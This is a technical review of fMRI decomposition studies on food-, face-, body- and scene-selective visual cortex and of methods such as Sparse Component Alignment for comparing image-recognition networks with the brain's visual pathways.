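Fang and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the original finding, then looked for the component in six new people. Factorizing each person's responses from scratch would have required thousands of images. Instead, as in the earlier BOLD5000 test, the team worked out the component's weights in a new brain from its known responses to NSD images. With ordinary least squares, for example, the calculation would be

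W = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀD

Here D holds the new person's responses to a small set of images, and R holds the responses that the components gave to the same images in the original data. The uncertainty of the food weight in each voxel is then

variance = σ² × [(RᵀR)⁻¹]_food,food

where σ² is the noise in that voxel. The researcher can reduce the second factor by choosing the right images. It is small if the food component's response varies widely across the set and does not rise and fall along with the other components. Fang and colleagues selected 50 photographs that minimized the variance of the food weights and used them as a localizer. They then measured the component's response to other images.

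| Images in the test | Result |
|---|---|
| NSD photographs not in the localizer | Higher response to food |
| The same photographs in greyscale | Very similar responses |
| Reachable surfaces, such as tabletops | Higher response to food, but a smaller difference |
| Single objects cut out on a white background | No higher response to food |

The component was in roughly the same place as before. The greyscale result confirms one of the encoding model's predictions and shows that the preference for food in photographs does not require colour. Tabletops with food produced a higher response than tabletops without it, so a table alone isn't enough. But a population that responds to food itself should also respond to food on a white background. Fang and colleagues concluded that the component is not selective for all images of food and that its selectivity may depend on context.

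### Could an imprecise localizer explain the result?

With only 50 images to go on, the weights must contain some error, and errors let other neural populations leak into the measured response. Suppose that a share λ of the response comes from the food component and the rest from other populations. The measured advantage of food over non-food is then

λa + (1 − λ)b

where a is the advantage in the food component and b is the advantage in the others. If the other populations have no preference, b is zero and the error just shrinks every result by the same factor. The same weights detected a preference for food in photographs, in greyscale and on tabletops. Simple imprecision therefore can't explain why a preference of the same true size would disappear for cut-outs.

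It could do so if the other populations preferred the non-food objects. With λ at 0.7, a food advantage of −0.7 in the other populations would cancel a true food advantage of 0.3. This is possible, since cut-out objects could strongly excite neighbouring tissue that responds to object shape. The localizer might also have favoured voxels that respond to food together with its setting, because all 50 of its images were photographs of scenes.

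Another reason for caution is that six people might be too few to detect a small preference for food in the cut-outs, and the poster's abstract gives no effect size for them. A significant result for photographs and a non-significant one for cut-outs need not differ significantly from each other, so a direct test would compare the size of the food advantage in the two. But the advantage was also smaller for tabletops than for full photographs, which supports a real effect of context more than the cut-out result alone would.

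### Other experiments with isolated food

Jain and colleagues had already scanned four new people while they viewed 82 greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds. In every person, regions beside the fusiform face area responded more to food than to faces, bodies, houses and words. The researchers concluded that neither colour nor scene context was the main cause of the food response.

But their comparison did not include ordinary objects. A population that responds to any small object might prefer food to all four of those categories. Fang and colleagues compared food with other objects, which is a harder test, so the two results may be compatible. Jain and colleagues also found that the food regions varied in position from person to person more than the face, body and place regions did. Averaging across brains would blur such regions, which may be another reason earlier studies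 missed them.

A team at the University of Trento included ordinary objects among its pictures. Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) presented the main results at a conference in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, and Cortinovis's doctoral thesis, *Action-Related Organization of Object Representations in Human Visual Cortex and Topographic Models*, gives the full account. Eighteen people saw greyscale pictures of faces, bodies, hands, food, tools, other objects that people handle, scenes and meaningless spiky shapes, all on a white background. The researchers located each person's food-selective voxels in a separate experiment.

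The voxels formed two clusters. The ventral one, between the face and scene areas, responded strongly to food and much less to everything else, including tools and other objects. This is the best evidence that some human visual cortex responds preferentially to food even without colour or a natural setting, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the food response always needs context.

The two teams may disagree because they measured different tissue. Fang and colleagues measured a weighted combination of voxels, whereas the Trento team measured small clusters it had picked for their preference for food. The lateral cluster in the left hemisphere behaved much more like the component in the 2024 retest. It preferred food to other objects in one experiment with natural backgrounds, but it responded to cut-out tools and spiky shapes about as strongly as to cut-out food. If the component's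 weights covered some tissue like this, its preference for food could fade when the background was removed. Researchers could check this guess by calculating the retest results separately for the ventral and lateral voxels.

Recordings from monkeys suggest the answer may also differ between neighbouring neurons. Bao and Gong (2025), in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, found three food-selective regions in four macaques and recorded individual neurons in the middle one. Some food-preferring neurons responded more strongly to realistic photographs of food, while others, nearer the surface of the cortex, were selective for cut-out food. A 2-millimetre voxel would probably contain both kinds, and its response to isolated food would depend on the mixture. The monkey region also resembled the human one in that its average responses to a set of images correlated best with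 those of human voxels in and around the food areas.

### Food as something to grasp

People pick up and move food in practised ways, much as they do tools. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposed that part of the apparent food response reflects this similarity. The experimenters chose foods that Americans usually eat with their hands and showed 20 people greyscale pictures of foods, tools, other objects and animals without backgrounds. They matched the categories for elongation because many tools are long and thin.

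Foods and tools, each compared with animals, activated similar parts of visual cortex. The overlap, measured as shared voxels divided by all voxels in either patch, averaged 43 percent in left lateral cortex and 36 percent in ventral cortex. The ventral figure is hard to interpret because other objects also produced a strong ventral response when compared with animals. The overlap there may show only that the region responds more to objects than to animals. The lateral overlap is more informative because other objects did not produce this response in lateral cortex.

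The Trento results support the same division. In left lateral cortex, Cortinovis divided the number of shared voxels by the size of the smaller patch and found an average overlap of 0.51 between food and tools. By this measure, the 43 percent from the earlier study would be about 0.60 if the patches were equal in size. The overlap was only 0.03 between food and hands, but 0.35 between hands and tools. Cortinovis suggests that food and tools share tissue because people can grasp both, and hands and tools because people use both to act on other things.

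This account fits the pattern of overlap but doesn't fully explain the lateral cluster. Spiky shapes with no known use produced as strong a response there as food, so the cluster may respond partly to shape. In the right hemisphere, it responded about equally to food, spiky shapes and bodies, and less to tools.

Graspability is a poor explanation for the ventral cluster's response to food, because the cluster responded weakly to tools and other handheld objects. The original component came from the ventral pathway, so the tool results are more useful for explaining food responses on the side of the brain than for relabeling the component.

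### Colour and groups of objects

Food often comes in groups of similar pieces, such as peas, pasta or grapes. In a second experiment, the Trento team varied colour and grouping separately. They showed the same 18 people foods and other objects, in colour or greyscale, either as a single item on a natural background or as a group of similar items. They chose non-food objects as colourful as the food.

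In the ventral cluster, coloured food produced a strong response whether there was one item or many. Coloured groups of non-food objects also produced a strong response, which in the left hemisphere was statistically indistinguishable from the response to food. Single coloured non-food objects did not. A population that detects food as such should not respond so strongly to colourful groups of other objects. The lateral clusters responded more strongly to food than to other objects regardless of colour, with weak evidence of a stronger response to single items (p = 0.08).

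Greyscale food did not produce a response significantly above the baseline in the ventral cluster, which seems to contradict the results from both the Trento team's own greyscale cut-outs and the 2024 retest. The baseline probably accounts for part of this, because it was the average response to the other conditions, including coloured food. Greyscale food could match that average and still produce a higher response than greyscale objects.

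In an analysis of activity patterns across voxels, colour also mattered more than grouping in the ventral cluster. The unique correlation with colour was 0.50 in the left hemisphere and 0.44 in the right. For grouping it was 0.27 in both hemispheres, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The earlier conference abstract by Cortinovis and colleagues reported the opposite order, with clutter contributing more than colour. The ventral cluster is sensitive to these properties in both versions, but their order of importance seems less certain.

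### Four readings of the label

The component could respond to food as such, to food in its usual setting, to things that people grasp, or to a bundle of visual properties that food tends to have. These readings make different predictions about images that researchers have now tested:

| | Cut-out food against other cut-out objects | Tools | Food without colour | Colourful groups of other objects |
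|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food as such | Food higher | Weak response | Little change | Weak response |
| Food in its setting | No difference | Weak response | Little change | Weak response |
| Graspable things | No difference if people can grasp both | Strong response | Little change | Strong only if graspable |
| Visual bundle | Depends on which properties remain | Weak unless they share the properties | Weaker response | Strong response |
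| Measured | No difference for Fang and colleagues; food higher in the ventral cluster for Cortinovis | Weak in the ventral cluster, strong in the left lateral one | Little change for Fang and colleagues; weaker in the ventral cluster for Cortinovis | Strong in the left ventral cluster |

No interpretation fits everything in the bottom row. The idea that the component responds to food itself explains the results of the original controls and the ventral cluster's response to isolated food, but not the null result in the 2024 retest or the strong response to colourful groups of objects.

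Context explains the retest better, and it also fits a 2025 review of the field by Margaret Henderson, Michael Tarr and Leila Wehbe. Williams reports in *Researchers Propose Framework To Identify Food Selectivity Origins in the Brain* that the reviewers found additional brain responses to food in context, perhaps because a natural setting brings to mind eating, company or other experiences of food. The claim that context adds to the response is weaker than the claim that the response occurs only in context, and it is easier to reconcile with the Trento cut-outs.

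A response to some combination of visual properties would explain the effects of colour and grouping, but the simplest versions of this idea have failed. Warm colour does not explain the preference for cool-coloured food, and no colour explains the preference for food in greyscale images. A more complicated combination is harder to rule out, because foods must share some visual properties for the brain to recognize them by sight. If that combination occurred in every food and nothing else, a neural population that responded to it could reasonably be called a food detector. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often the population fails to respond to food or responds to other things, and the clearest error so far is its response to colourful groups of objects.

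For now, "food in photographs of everyday scenes" is a safer description of the component than "food". The evidence for a more general preference is strongest in the ventral cluster. Pairs like the banana and the crescent moon would be a good test of that preference. The 2022 study tested them only on a model, but people could view them in a scanner, with and without a natural background.

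## Categories or dimensions in face, body and scene areas

The face, body and scene areas are better established than the food component, but neuroscientists disagree about what their selectivity means. On the categorical view, each area specializes in one kind of thing. On the dimensional view, visual cortex represents many continuous properties, such as how animate an object is or how open a scene looks, and an area appears selective for faces because faces score highly on the few properties its neurons respond to. Decompositions of unlabelled responses have produced evidence for both views.

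### Grouping voxels by the shape of their responses

The categorical view was the first to be tested this way. In *Discovering Structure in the Space of fMRI Selectivity Profiles*, Lashkari, Vul and colleagues (2010) introduced a clustering method that groups voxels whose responses have the same shape, regardless of how strong the responses are or where the voxels lie. Lashkari's doctoral thesis, *In Search of Functional Specificity in the Brain* (2011), gives the details.

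The strength of a voxel's signal depends partly on accidents such as its distance from a large blood vessel. The researchers therefore divided each voxel's list of responses, b, by its length:

x = b / ‖b‖

A voxel that responds to faces, bodies and scenes at (3, 1, 1) and another that responds at (6, 2, 2) then have the same profile. Each voxel becomes a point on a sphere, and the model assumes that the points come from K clusters:

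p(x) = Σ w_k C(ζ) exp(ζ x·m_k)

Here m_k is the central profile of cluster k, w_k is the cluster's share of the voxels, ζ sets how tightly voxels gather around the centres, and C(ζ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product x·m_k equals 1 when a voxel's profile x matches the centre and falls as the two diverge.

The algorithm repeatedly calculates the probability that each voxel belongs to each cluster, then moves each centre to the average direction of the voxels, weighted by those probabilities. If ζ is 10 and two clusters are equally large, a voxel with a similarity of 0.9 to one centre and 0.6 to the other is e³, or about 20, times as likely to belong to the closer cluster. These probabilities measure uncertainty about which cluster a voxel belongs to, whereas the weights in NMF can describe a voxel as part face and part body.

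Kanwisher's early test with eight categories, each split in two, used this method. In Lashkari's results from six people, two of the ten clusters preferred bodies, one preferred faces and two preferred scenes. The clusters' profiles correlated on average at 0.77 to 0.96 with the matching profiles from individual people, compared with about 0.40 in shuffled data. Vul and colleagues later showed similar results from 11 people.

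### Clusters from 69 separate pictures

That experiment still averaged the responses to all the pictures in a block. Vul and colleagues next estimated a separate response to each of 69 pictures, so the algorithm had no information about which pictures belonged together. The pictures showed animals, bodies, cars, faces, scenes, shoes, tools, trees and vases. Eleven people each spent two two-hour sessions in the scanner and reported whether each picture drifted left or right. Even if a voxel's response to each picture could only be high or low, there would be 2⁶⁹ possible profiles, or about 6 × 10²⁰.

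The researchers asked for ten clusters, which they called systems. A clustering algorithm always returns the number of clusters requested, so they had to check which were real. They clustered everyone's voxels together, then each person's separately. They matched the pooled clusters' profiles with the individual ones to maximize the total correlation, and scored each pooled profile by its average correlation with its matches.

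Choosing the best pairs produces positive scores even when people have nothing in common. To measure this effect, the researchers relabelled the pictures differently for each person, which kept the structure within each brain but removed any structure the brains shared. Lashkari reports a highest score of 0.36 in 1,000 samples of relabelled data. In the real data, the body system scored 0.76, the face system 0.73 and the scene system 0.70. Four other systems scored between 0.49 and 0.60, and the remaining three scored below 0.36.

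Vul and colleagues tested the labels by taking the category of the picture that produced the strongest response in each system and checking how well the system's responses distinguished that category among the other 68 pictures. The responses of the face, body and scene systems all did this reliably. When they formed clusters using half of the pictures, the four most consistent systems showed the same preferences for the other half.

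Three of the other significant systems resembled clusters from early visual cortex and lay mostly at the back of the brain. The last one, System 5, responded strongly to bodies and animals but weakly to faces and trees. Neither "animate" nor "living" described it, so the researchers left it unnamed. It is unlikely to be noise, because it formed a largely continuous patch in similar places across people.

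When Vul and colleagues called face, place and body selectivity dominant, they meant that these profiles were the most robust, not that they filled the most tissue. By their count, the three systems held only about 19 percent of the clustered voxels in an average participant, while two of the systems that resembled early visual cortex held 48 percent. The experiment could not have found selectivity for food or text, because no picture represented either category. It also could not rule out many small groups of voxels with their own profiles, which together might carry detailed information about objects.

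In *Search for patterns of functional specificity in the brain* (2012), Lashkari, Sridharan and colleagues applied a more elaborate model to the 69 pictures. The model estimated the number of systems from the data and allowed the systems to vary between people. Face, body and scene profiles appeared again, along with areas where faces lowered the response.

### Several dimensions inside each area

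In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026) instead started with voxels that a localizer had shown to prefer faces, bodies or scenes, and asked what else those voxels represent. They used data from the four people who had completed every session of the Natural Scenes Dataset. They analysed the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and the parahippocampal place area, and found similar results in three further areas.

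The algorithm was the Bayesian NMF that Khosla and colleagues had used on the whole high-level ventral region. Van Dyck and colleagues applied it separately to each area in each person, and called the resulting components dimensions. To choose their number, they divided the images into two sets and the voxels into two sets, which cut the table of responses into four blocks. They factorized one block,

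X₂₂ ≈ RW

and predicted the block that shares neither its images nor its voxels:

X₁₁ ≈ X₁₂ W⁺ R⁺ X₂₁

The plus signs mark pseudo-inverses, which replace division for tables that are not square. X₁₂ gives the old voxels' responses to the new images, and X₂₁ gives the new voxels' responses to the old images. Extra components that fit only noise make the prediction worse, so the researchers tried from 1 to 100 components in steps of three and chose the number with the lowest error for each person and area.

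They combined the results of 100 runs, matched dimensions between people much as Khosla and colleagues had, and kept each set of matching dimensions whose average correlation exceeded 0.3. To label each dimension, they had 38 people describe what its 20 highest-scoring images had in common, then used CLIP to select the descriptions that best fitted the dimension's responses to all the images.

| Area | Consistent dimensions | Mean correlation between people | Response variance explained | Content related to the preferred category | Other content |
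|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | 8 | 0.46 | 33% | Faces, groups, bodies, animals | Food, text |
| Extrastriate body area | 20 | 0.49 | 39% | Whole bodies, hands, arms, sports | Food, text, transport, indoor scenes |
| Parahippocampal place area | 10 | 0.45 | 29% | Indoor or outdoor, open or enclosed | Food, people |

In every area, the most consistent dimensions were for its preferred category, and dimensions for other content were less consistent. Many dimensions extended beyond the area they came from. For example, a face dimension from the body area reappeared in several face areas, and dimensions from the body area predicted responses in scene areas. Within an area, most dimensions had their largest weights in separate clusters of voxels.

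Van Dyck and colleagues considered whether the eight dimensions in the face area might be points on a single scale, from very face-like to not at all face-like. The raw profiles were all similar, with average cosine similarities above 0.64. After the researchers subtracted the average profile, the similarities in the face area fell to about −0.13.

That low figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting the average from n profiles makes them sum to zero. If the profiles have equal magnitude, their average similarity must then be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.14 for eight profiles. The pattern of similarities is more informative. If the profiles lay on a single scale, the face-related ones should have resembled each other much more than they resembled the food and text profiles, but in the face area they didn't. In the body and scene areas, the differences were small.

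### The most selective voxels

A localizer threshold lets in some voxels with only a mild preference. These could supply the extra dimensions while the core of each area responded to one category. Van Dyck and colleagues therefore compared each voxel's selectivity in the localizer with how narrowly it was tuned. They measured tuning with an index of sparseness:

s = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √Σx_i²) / (√n − 1)

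Here x_i is the voxel's weight on dimension i and n is the number of dimensions. The index is 1 if a voxel has weight on only one dimension and 0 if it has equal weight on all of them.

If category-selective voxels were narrowly tuned, sparseness should have increased with selectivity. The average correlation between the two was −0.03 in the body area, −0.01 in the scene area and 0.23 (p = 0.06) in the face area. The face-area result leans towards the categorical view but accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation between voxels. Highly face-selective voxels also responded to the body and animal dimensions, and highly scene-selective voxels also responded to transport, furniture and people.

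The sparseness index ignores the sign of the weights, which weakens it as a test of the categorical view. A voxel in the face area with a weight of 1 on faces and −0.3 on each of the other seven dimensions would be highly selective for faces, yet its sparseness would be only 0.22. The positive responses to other dimensions are therefore stronger evidence against the categorical view than the sparseness scores are.

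Even those responses are hard to interpret when the stimuli are everyday photographs. Animals have faces and photographs of bodies usually include heads, so a population that responded only to faces would respond to both, as well as to groups of people and sports. Responses to food and text are harder to explain this way. But the face area lies beside regions that prefer food and words, and the text dimension did extend into the visual word form area, so some of the face area's voxels may include neurons from a neighbouring population.

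This result also appears to conflict with the 2022 study, in which the 1 percent of voxels with the largest face weights were about as selective as the face component. The two findings are compatible if only a small core of the area is nearly pure, because a correlation across every voxel in the area could easily miss that core.

### Dimensions from human judgements

*Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) uses dimensions derived from behaviour instead of decomposing brain responses. It starts with 66 dimensions that explain people's judgments of how similar objects are, and predicts fMRI responses from each picture's scores on them. The dimensions predicted responses better than object categories did. Much of visual cortex had mixed tuning, while category-selective areas had sparse tuning, with most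 of the weight on a few dimensions.

To see what each region preferred, Contier and colleagues averaged its voxels' weights and searched 26,107 object images, most of them new to the participants, for those whose scores best matched that average. The best matches for early visual regions had fine, colourful, repeating patterns, consistent with earlier research on those regions.

This is useful independent support for the dimensional view, because the dimensions came from behaviour, not from fMRI data. Van Dyck and colleagues report that maps of their own dimensions closely resembled those of the behavioural ones. But better prediction doesn't settle the dispute, because a dimension can score some faces higher than others, whereas a category label is the same for every face. A voxel that responds only to faces is as category-selective as a voxel can be, but if it responds more to large faces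 seen from the front, graded scores will predict its responses better than the label "face" will.

The relevant dimensions might also be simpler visual properties. Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023) found that category-selective areas have preferences for low-level features that their category selectivity does not explain. In *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017) grouped over 100,000 scenes by the orientation, fineness and position of their visual detail. These groups produced distinct patterns of response in the parahippocampal place area, even though they did not correspond to ordinary kinds of scene.

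### How the analysis favours one answer

The best argument for the categorical view is that the same few profiles rank highest across different people and algorithms. They were even the most consistent dimensions in the within-area study. The dimensional view explains more detail, including why an area responds more to some members of its category than to others. It can also treat category selectivity as a special case. A voxel whose response is a weighted sum of many properties will behave like a category detector if one weight is much larger than the rest and that property is nearly all-or-none.

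The studies differ in ways that would affect the result even if they had all measured the same brain:

| | Vul and colleagues | Khosla and colleagues | Van Dyck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Ventral pathway | High-level ventral pathway | One selective area at a time |
| Images | 69 pictures from nine categories | Thousands of everyday photographs | Thousands of everyday photographs |
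| Profiles per voxel | One | Several | Several |
| Test of agreement between people | Relabelled pictures | Correlation above 0.5 | Correlation above 0.3 |
| Result | Seven systems, three of them for familiar categories | Five components | 8, 20 and 10 dimensions |

The choice of region probably matters most. Across the whole ventral pathway, voxels differ most in which category they prefer, such as faces or scenes, so a small number of components will describe those differences first. Inside the face area, every voxel prefers faces, so one component can describe what the voxels share and any others must describe how they differ. Suppose 30 voxels in a face area of 300 also respond to food. They make up 10 percent of that area but only 0.5 percent of a region with 6,000 voxels, where the algorithm could easily treat them as a minor detail. An analysis of one area will therefore report several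 dimensions unless the area's voxels are almost identical.

The rule for combining profiles also matters. Lashkari discusses a voxel that responds to both faces and bodies. ICA would describe its response as the sum of a face component and a body component, whereas clustering would create a face-and-body system if enough voxels responded the same way. Lashkari preferred the clustering description because a search for new kinds of selectivity should be able to find such combinations. But the voxel's response alone doesn't show which description is right.

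Using more components tends to divide categories into finer parts. When Vul and colleagues raised the number of clusters from 10 to 25, the animal and body system split into two versions with slightly different profiles. *Core Neural Dimensions of Functionally Selective Areas in the Human Visual Cortex* (2024), an earlier conference paper by van Dyck's team, analysed data from the same four people with a stricter localizer threshold and a different criterion for the number of components. It reported between 3 and 15 dimensions in each of six areas. The general finding held with both methods, but we can learn little about the brain from the exact counts.

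A stricter cutoff for agreement between people would also make the same analysis look more categorical. The average correlation between people was below 0.5 in all three areas, so the 2022 study's cutoff would have removed at least some of the 38 dimensions, most likely those for non-preferred content.

Finally, eight pictures of bodies are too few to separate hands from arms, while thousands of photographs include many examples of each. But the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset form clusters of similar images, which can bias the result towards categories by making a gradual response look like a step.

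### What would separate the two views

Van Dyck and colleagues set out three possible outcomes. A few dimensions for the preferred category, confined to its area, would favour the categorical view. Dimensions that crossed category boundaries and extended throughout visual cortex would favour the dimensional view. A mixture, with local clusters that belong to wider maps, would suggest that both views describe the same organization. They found the mixture, but this outcome is consistent with both an area of face-selective neurons with some neighbours mixed in and an area in which every neuron combines several properties.

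A sharper test would use pictures that contain no faces or bodies. Researchers could use the face area's food and text dimensions to choose isolated objects and words that should produce strong or weak responses, then show them to new people and measure only the most face-selective voxels. All the pictures should produce similarly weak responses if those voxels respond only to faces, but the responses should follow the predicted order if the voxels are tuned to several dimensions. Images that gradually change from a face into another object could also show whether the response falls gradually or suddenly.

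Voxel data alone can't show whether individual neurons are specialized, and van Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may be more discrete at a finer scale. Recordings from many neurons within one face area would show whether faces and text activate the same neurons or separate populations.

In *How Our Brain Is Both Specialized and Flexible* (2026), a news item from his research centre, CMBB, van Dyck suggests that specialized areas probably do far more for vision than recognize their preferred category. The decomposition shows that the face area's responses carry information about food and text, but not that the rest of the brain uses that information. If the rest of the brain does use it, disrupting the face area should make food or words harder to recognize, as well as faces.

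## Do artificial networks contain the same components?

Researchers can factorize the responses of an artificial neural network in the same way as those of a brain, with each column of the table holding the activity of one network unit instead of one voxel. An image-recognition network has no social or nutritional needs, so if it develops components for faces or food, those components don't depend on such needs.

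Marvi and colleagues made this comparison because two findings seemed to conflict. High-level visual cortex has three pathways: the ventral pathway recognizes objects, the dorsal pathway guides actions such as reaching, and the lateral pathway handles motion and social information. Yet earlier studies found that a single network trained to recognize objects could predict responses in all three about equally well. Either the pathways are more alike than neuroscientists think, or the usual methods of comparison don't detect their differences.

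### Components in three visual pathways

The researchers first tested the factorization on simulated data with known components. They made the data by multiplying a table of sparse response profiles by a table of sparse weights and adding a little noise. They then tried to recover the profiles with PCA, standard NMF and two sparse forms of NMF, including the Bayesian form from the 2022 food study. They scored each method by the average correlation between recovered and true profiles, paired to make that average as high as possible. Sparse decomposition recovered the profiles most accurately. The algorithm can therefore find sparse components when they exist, but a simulation can't show whether they exist in cortex.

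They then applied Bayesian NMF separately to each pathway in the four people who had completed every session of the Natural Scenes Dataset. As in the 2022 study, they extracted 20 components and kept those whose median correlation between people was above 0.5. To check the labels, they asked 125 online participants to rate the shared images on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant answered one question about 250 images, such as how much motion was occurring or whether they could reach the contents by moving only their arms. For the five ventral categories, they reused the ratings from 2022.

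| Pathway | Components, with the correlation between responses and ratings |
|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces (0.80), bodies (0.70), scenes (0.63), food (0.60), text (0.44) |
| Lateral | Implied motion (0.66), group interactions (0.45), hand actions (0.45), reachable space (0.31), scenes (0.30) |
| Dorsal | Implied motion (0.43), scenes (0.39) |

The lateral components fit earlier evidence that this pathway processes social information, and they suggest that it processes groups of people and hand actions separately. But some of the labels are weak. Ratings of reachable space account for only about 10 percent of the variation in that component's responses, compared with 44 percent for implied motion. A low correlation doesn't always mean a label is wrong, since the text component's correlation was also only 0.44 even though its location agreed well with a separate localizer scan. The new lateral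 components don't yet have that kind of support.

The labels for the lateral components may also overlap. A photograph of a tennis match shows motion and hands, and often people interacting. The correlations alone can't show which of these features drives a component. The researchers also chose the labels by looking at some of the same images that participants later rated. Partial correlations like those in the food study would help, as would new images that show hands without motion or groups of people standing apart.

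The dorsal results are the least certain. The paper links the dorsal components to scenes and implied motion in its results section but to group interactions and scenes in its discussion, and the abstract calls them less interpretable. The dorsal pathway helps people act, but the participants were lying still and looking at photographs. Marvi and colleagues say that a full account of the dorsal and lateral pathways would require more varied stimuli and tasks.

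### Components in image-recognition networks

The researchers then gave the same photographs to seven networks: an untrained AlexNet and six networks trained on ImageNet. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. Some of the trained networks had learned to predict ImageNet's category labels. Others were self-supervised, meaning they had learned without labels, for example by learning to produce similar responses to two altered versions of the same picture.

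The untrained network's components seemed selective for simple visual features. The trained networks had components for a few categories, including faces, scenes, words and various animals. Visual similarity dominated these components' response profiles, so the images that activated a component most strongly tended to look alike. Neither the architecture nor the training objective made a notable difference.

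The networks therefore share at least the face, scene and text components with the ventral pathway. This judgment is based on the images that each component responds to most strongly, and two components can have similar top images but respond differently to the rest. A numerical comparison has to use all the images and be sensitive to how each system divides its responses among components.

### Why the usual comparisons ignore rotation

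One standard comparison predicts each voxel's response from a weighted sum of the network's units. If X holds the network's responses, with one row for each image and one column for each unit, the prediction for a voxel is Xb, where b is a list of weights. Now rotate the network's responses by a matrix Q, so that every new unit is a mixture of the old ones. The weights Qᵀb give

(XQ)(Qᵀb) = X(QQᵀ)b = Xb

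because QQᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation. The predictions are exactly the same. Marvi and colleagues used ridge regression, which also penalizes the sum of the squared weights, but rotation leaves that sum unchanged too. A network with separate units for faces and scenes therefore gets the same score as one whose units all respond to mixtures of the two.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates how different the responses to each pair of images are, once in the brain and once in the network, and correlates the two lists of differences without fitting any weights. Suppose a face produces the activity (1, 0) in two units and a scene produces (0, 1). The distance between them is about 1.41. A rotation of 45 degrees changes the activity to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both images now affect both units, but the distance is the same.

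Marvi and colleagues measured differences with correlations instead of distances. Rotation can change correlations slightly, because calculating each one involves subtracting the average activity across units. In their simulations, however, the rotated versions still scored as highly similar to the original under RSA.

Marvi and colleagues argue that rotation matters because the brain's wiring is limited. A downstream neuron receives input from only a small subset of the neurons in an earlier area, so it matters which of them carry the information. Rotation wouldn't matter if the next stage of the brain could combine signals from every neuron.

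### How Sparse Component Alignment works

Marvi and colleagues developed Sparse Component Alignment (SCA) to compare systems in a way that depends on these axes of tuning. It works in five steps:

1. Factorize the responses of one system, such as the ventral pathway, with a single run of Bayesian NMF.
2. For each image, find the component that responds most strongly.
3. Make a table with a row and a column for every image. Enter 1 if two images have the same strongest component and 0 if they don't.
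4. Repeat this for 50 runs and average the tables. If photographs of a pizza and a salad have the same strongest component in 45 runs, their entry is 0.9.
5. Do the same for the other system and correlate the two averaged tables, counting each pair of images once. With 1,000 images there are 499,500 pairs.

The table refers only to pairs of images, so network components don't have to be matched to brain components. In the simulations, rotating the data by about 2 to 9 degrees in each plane was enough to lower the SCA score. Larger rotations and rotations in more planes lowered it further.

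The method also throws away a lot of information. If a photograph of someone eating produces a response of 5 in the face component and 4.9 in the food component, SCA counts it only as a face image. Which component is strongest depends partly on how the factorization scales the components relative to one another.

The scores below are for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The three measures use different scales, so the useful comparison is between the pathways in each row.

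| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse Component Alignment | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Linear prediction from AlexNet fits the ventral and lateral pathways equally well and the dorsal pathway somewhat better. But AlexNet's alignment with the ventral pathway, as measured by SCA, is four times as high as with the lateral pathway and about three times as high as with the dorsal pathway. Its lateral and dorsal SCA scores are close to those of an untrained network. The other trained networks show a similar pattern.

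The researchers also tried linear prediction and RSA with the components' responses instead of those of the original units and voxels. This changed the results somewhat but didn't fully reproduce the SCA pattern, so that pattern also depends on grouping images by their strongest component.

These results are good evidence that linear prediction can hide a large difference between a network and the brain. A network may contain the information needed to predict lateral responses without organizing it as the lateral pathway does. This would also reconcile SCA with *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025), which used RSA and found that brains and networks share a lateral-dorsal route tuned to biological and social content. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that two systems can have high representational alignment even if they share only some features.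 Other tests can separate models that linear prediction cannot. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well but differed when researchers used them to design images to control the firing of neurons in monkeys.

However, the low lateral and dorsal scores may not be entirely due to the networks. SCA relies on stable components, and the components in these two pathways had weaker labels. If they also vary more between runs or between people, their SCA scores would be low with any network. The score between two people's brains would be a useful ceiling for each pathway.

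SCA also doesn't show that AlexNet and the ventral pathway contain the same components, because two systems can group many of the same images together without having matching components. For example, a network might have one component for dogs and another for birds where the brain has neither. The researchers tested for matching components more directly by pairing each brain component with one network component, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average correlation. They found only modest similarity for all three pathways, including the ventral one. However, the average covers all 20 components, and only five of the ventral ones were consistent between people, so even two brains might not score very highly.

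### Are the axes shared?

If brains and networks really favour the same axes, researchers should be able to detect this without factorizing the responses at all. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, developed such a test. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, explain how it works. For each unit or voxel in one system, the test finds the single most correlated unit in the other system, then measures the correlation again with new stimuli. It averages the results over all the pairs:

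s = (1/n) Σ corr(x_m(j), y_j)

Here y_j is the response of unit j in the target system, x_m(j) is the response of its partner, and n is the number of units in the target. The researchers then rotate the first system gradually and repeat the matching. If its axes were arbitrary, a rotated version would match just as well on average. If the score falls as the rotation increases, the original axes are privileged.

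Khosla and colleagues found axes that are consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes require fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring, and that they improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. De Varda and colleagues found a much weaker preference for particular axes in language models than in sensory cortex and vision networks.

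The consistency between people is important support for voxel decomposition, because a factorization that depends on the axes would mean little if each brain's axes were arbitrary. But voxels can have consistent tuning only if neurons with similar preferences sit near each other. Consistent voxel axes therefore partly reflect how the brain arranges its neurons, and they don't show how selective each neuron is.

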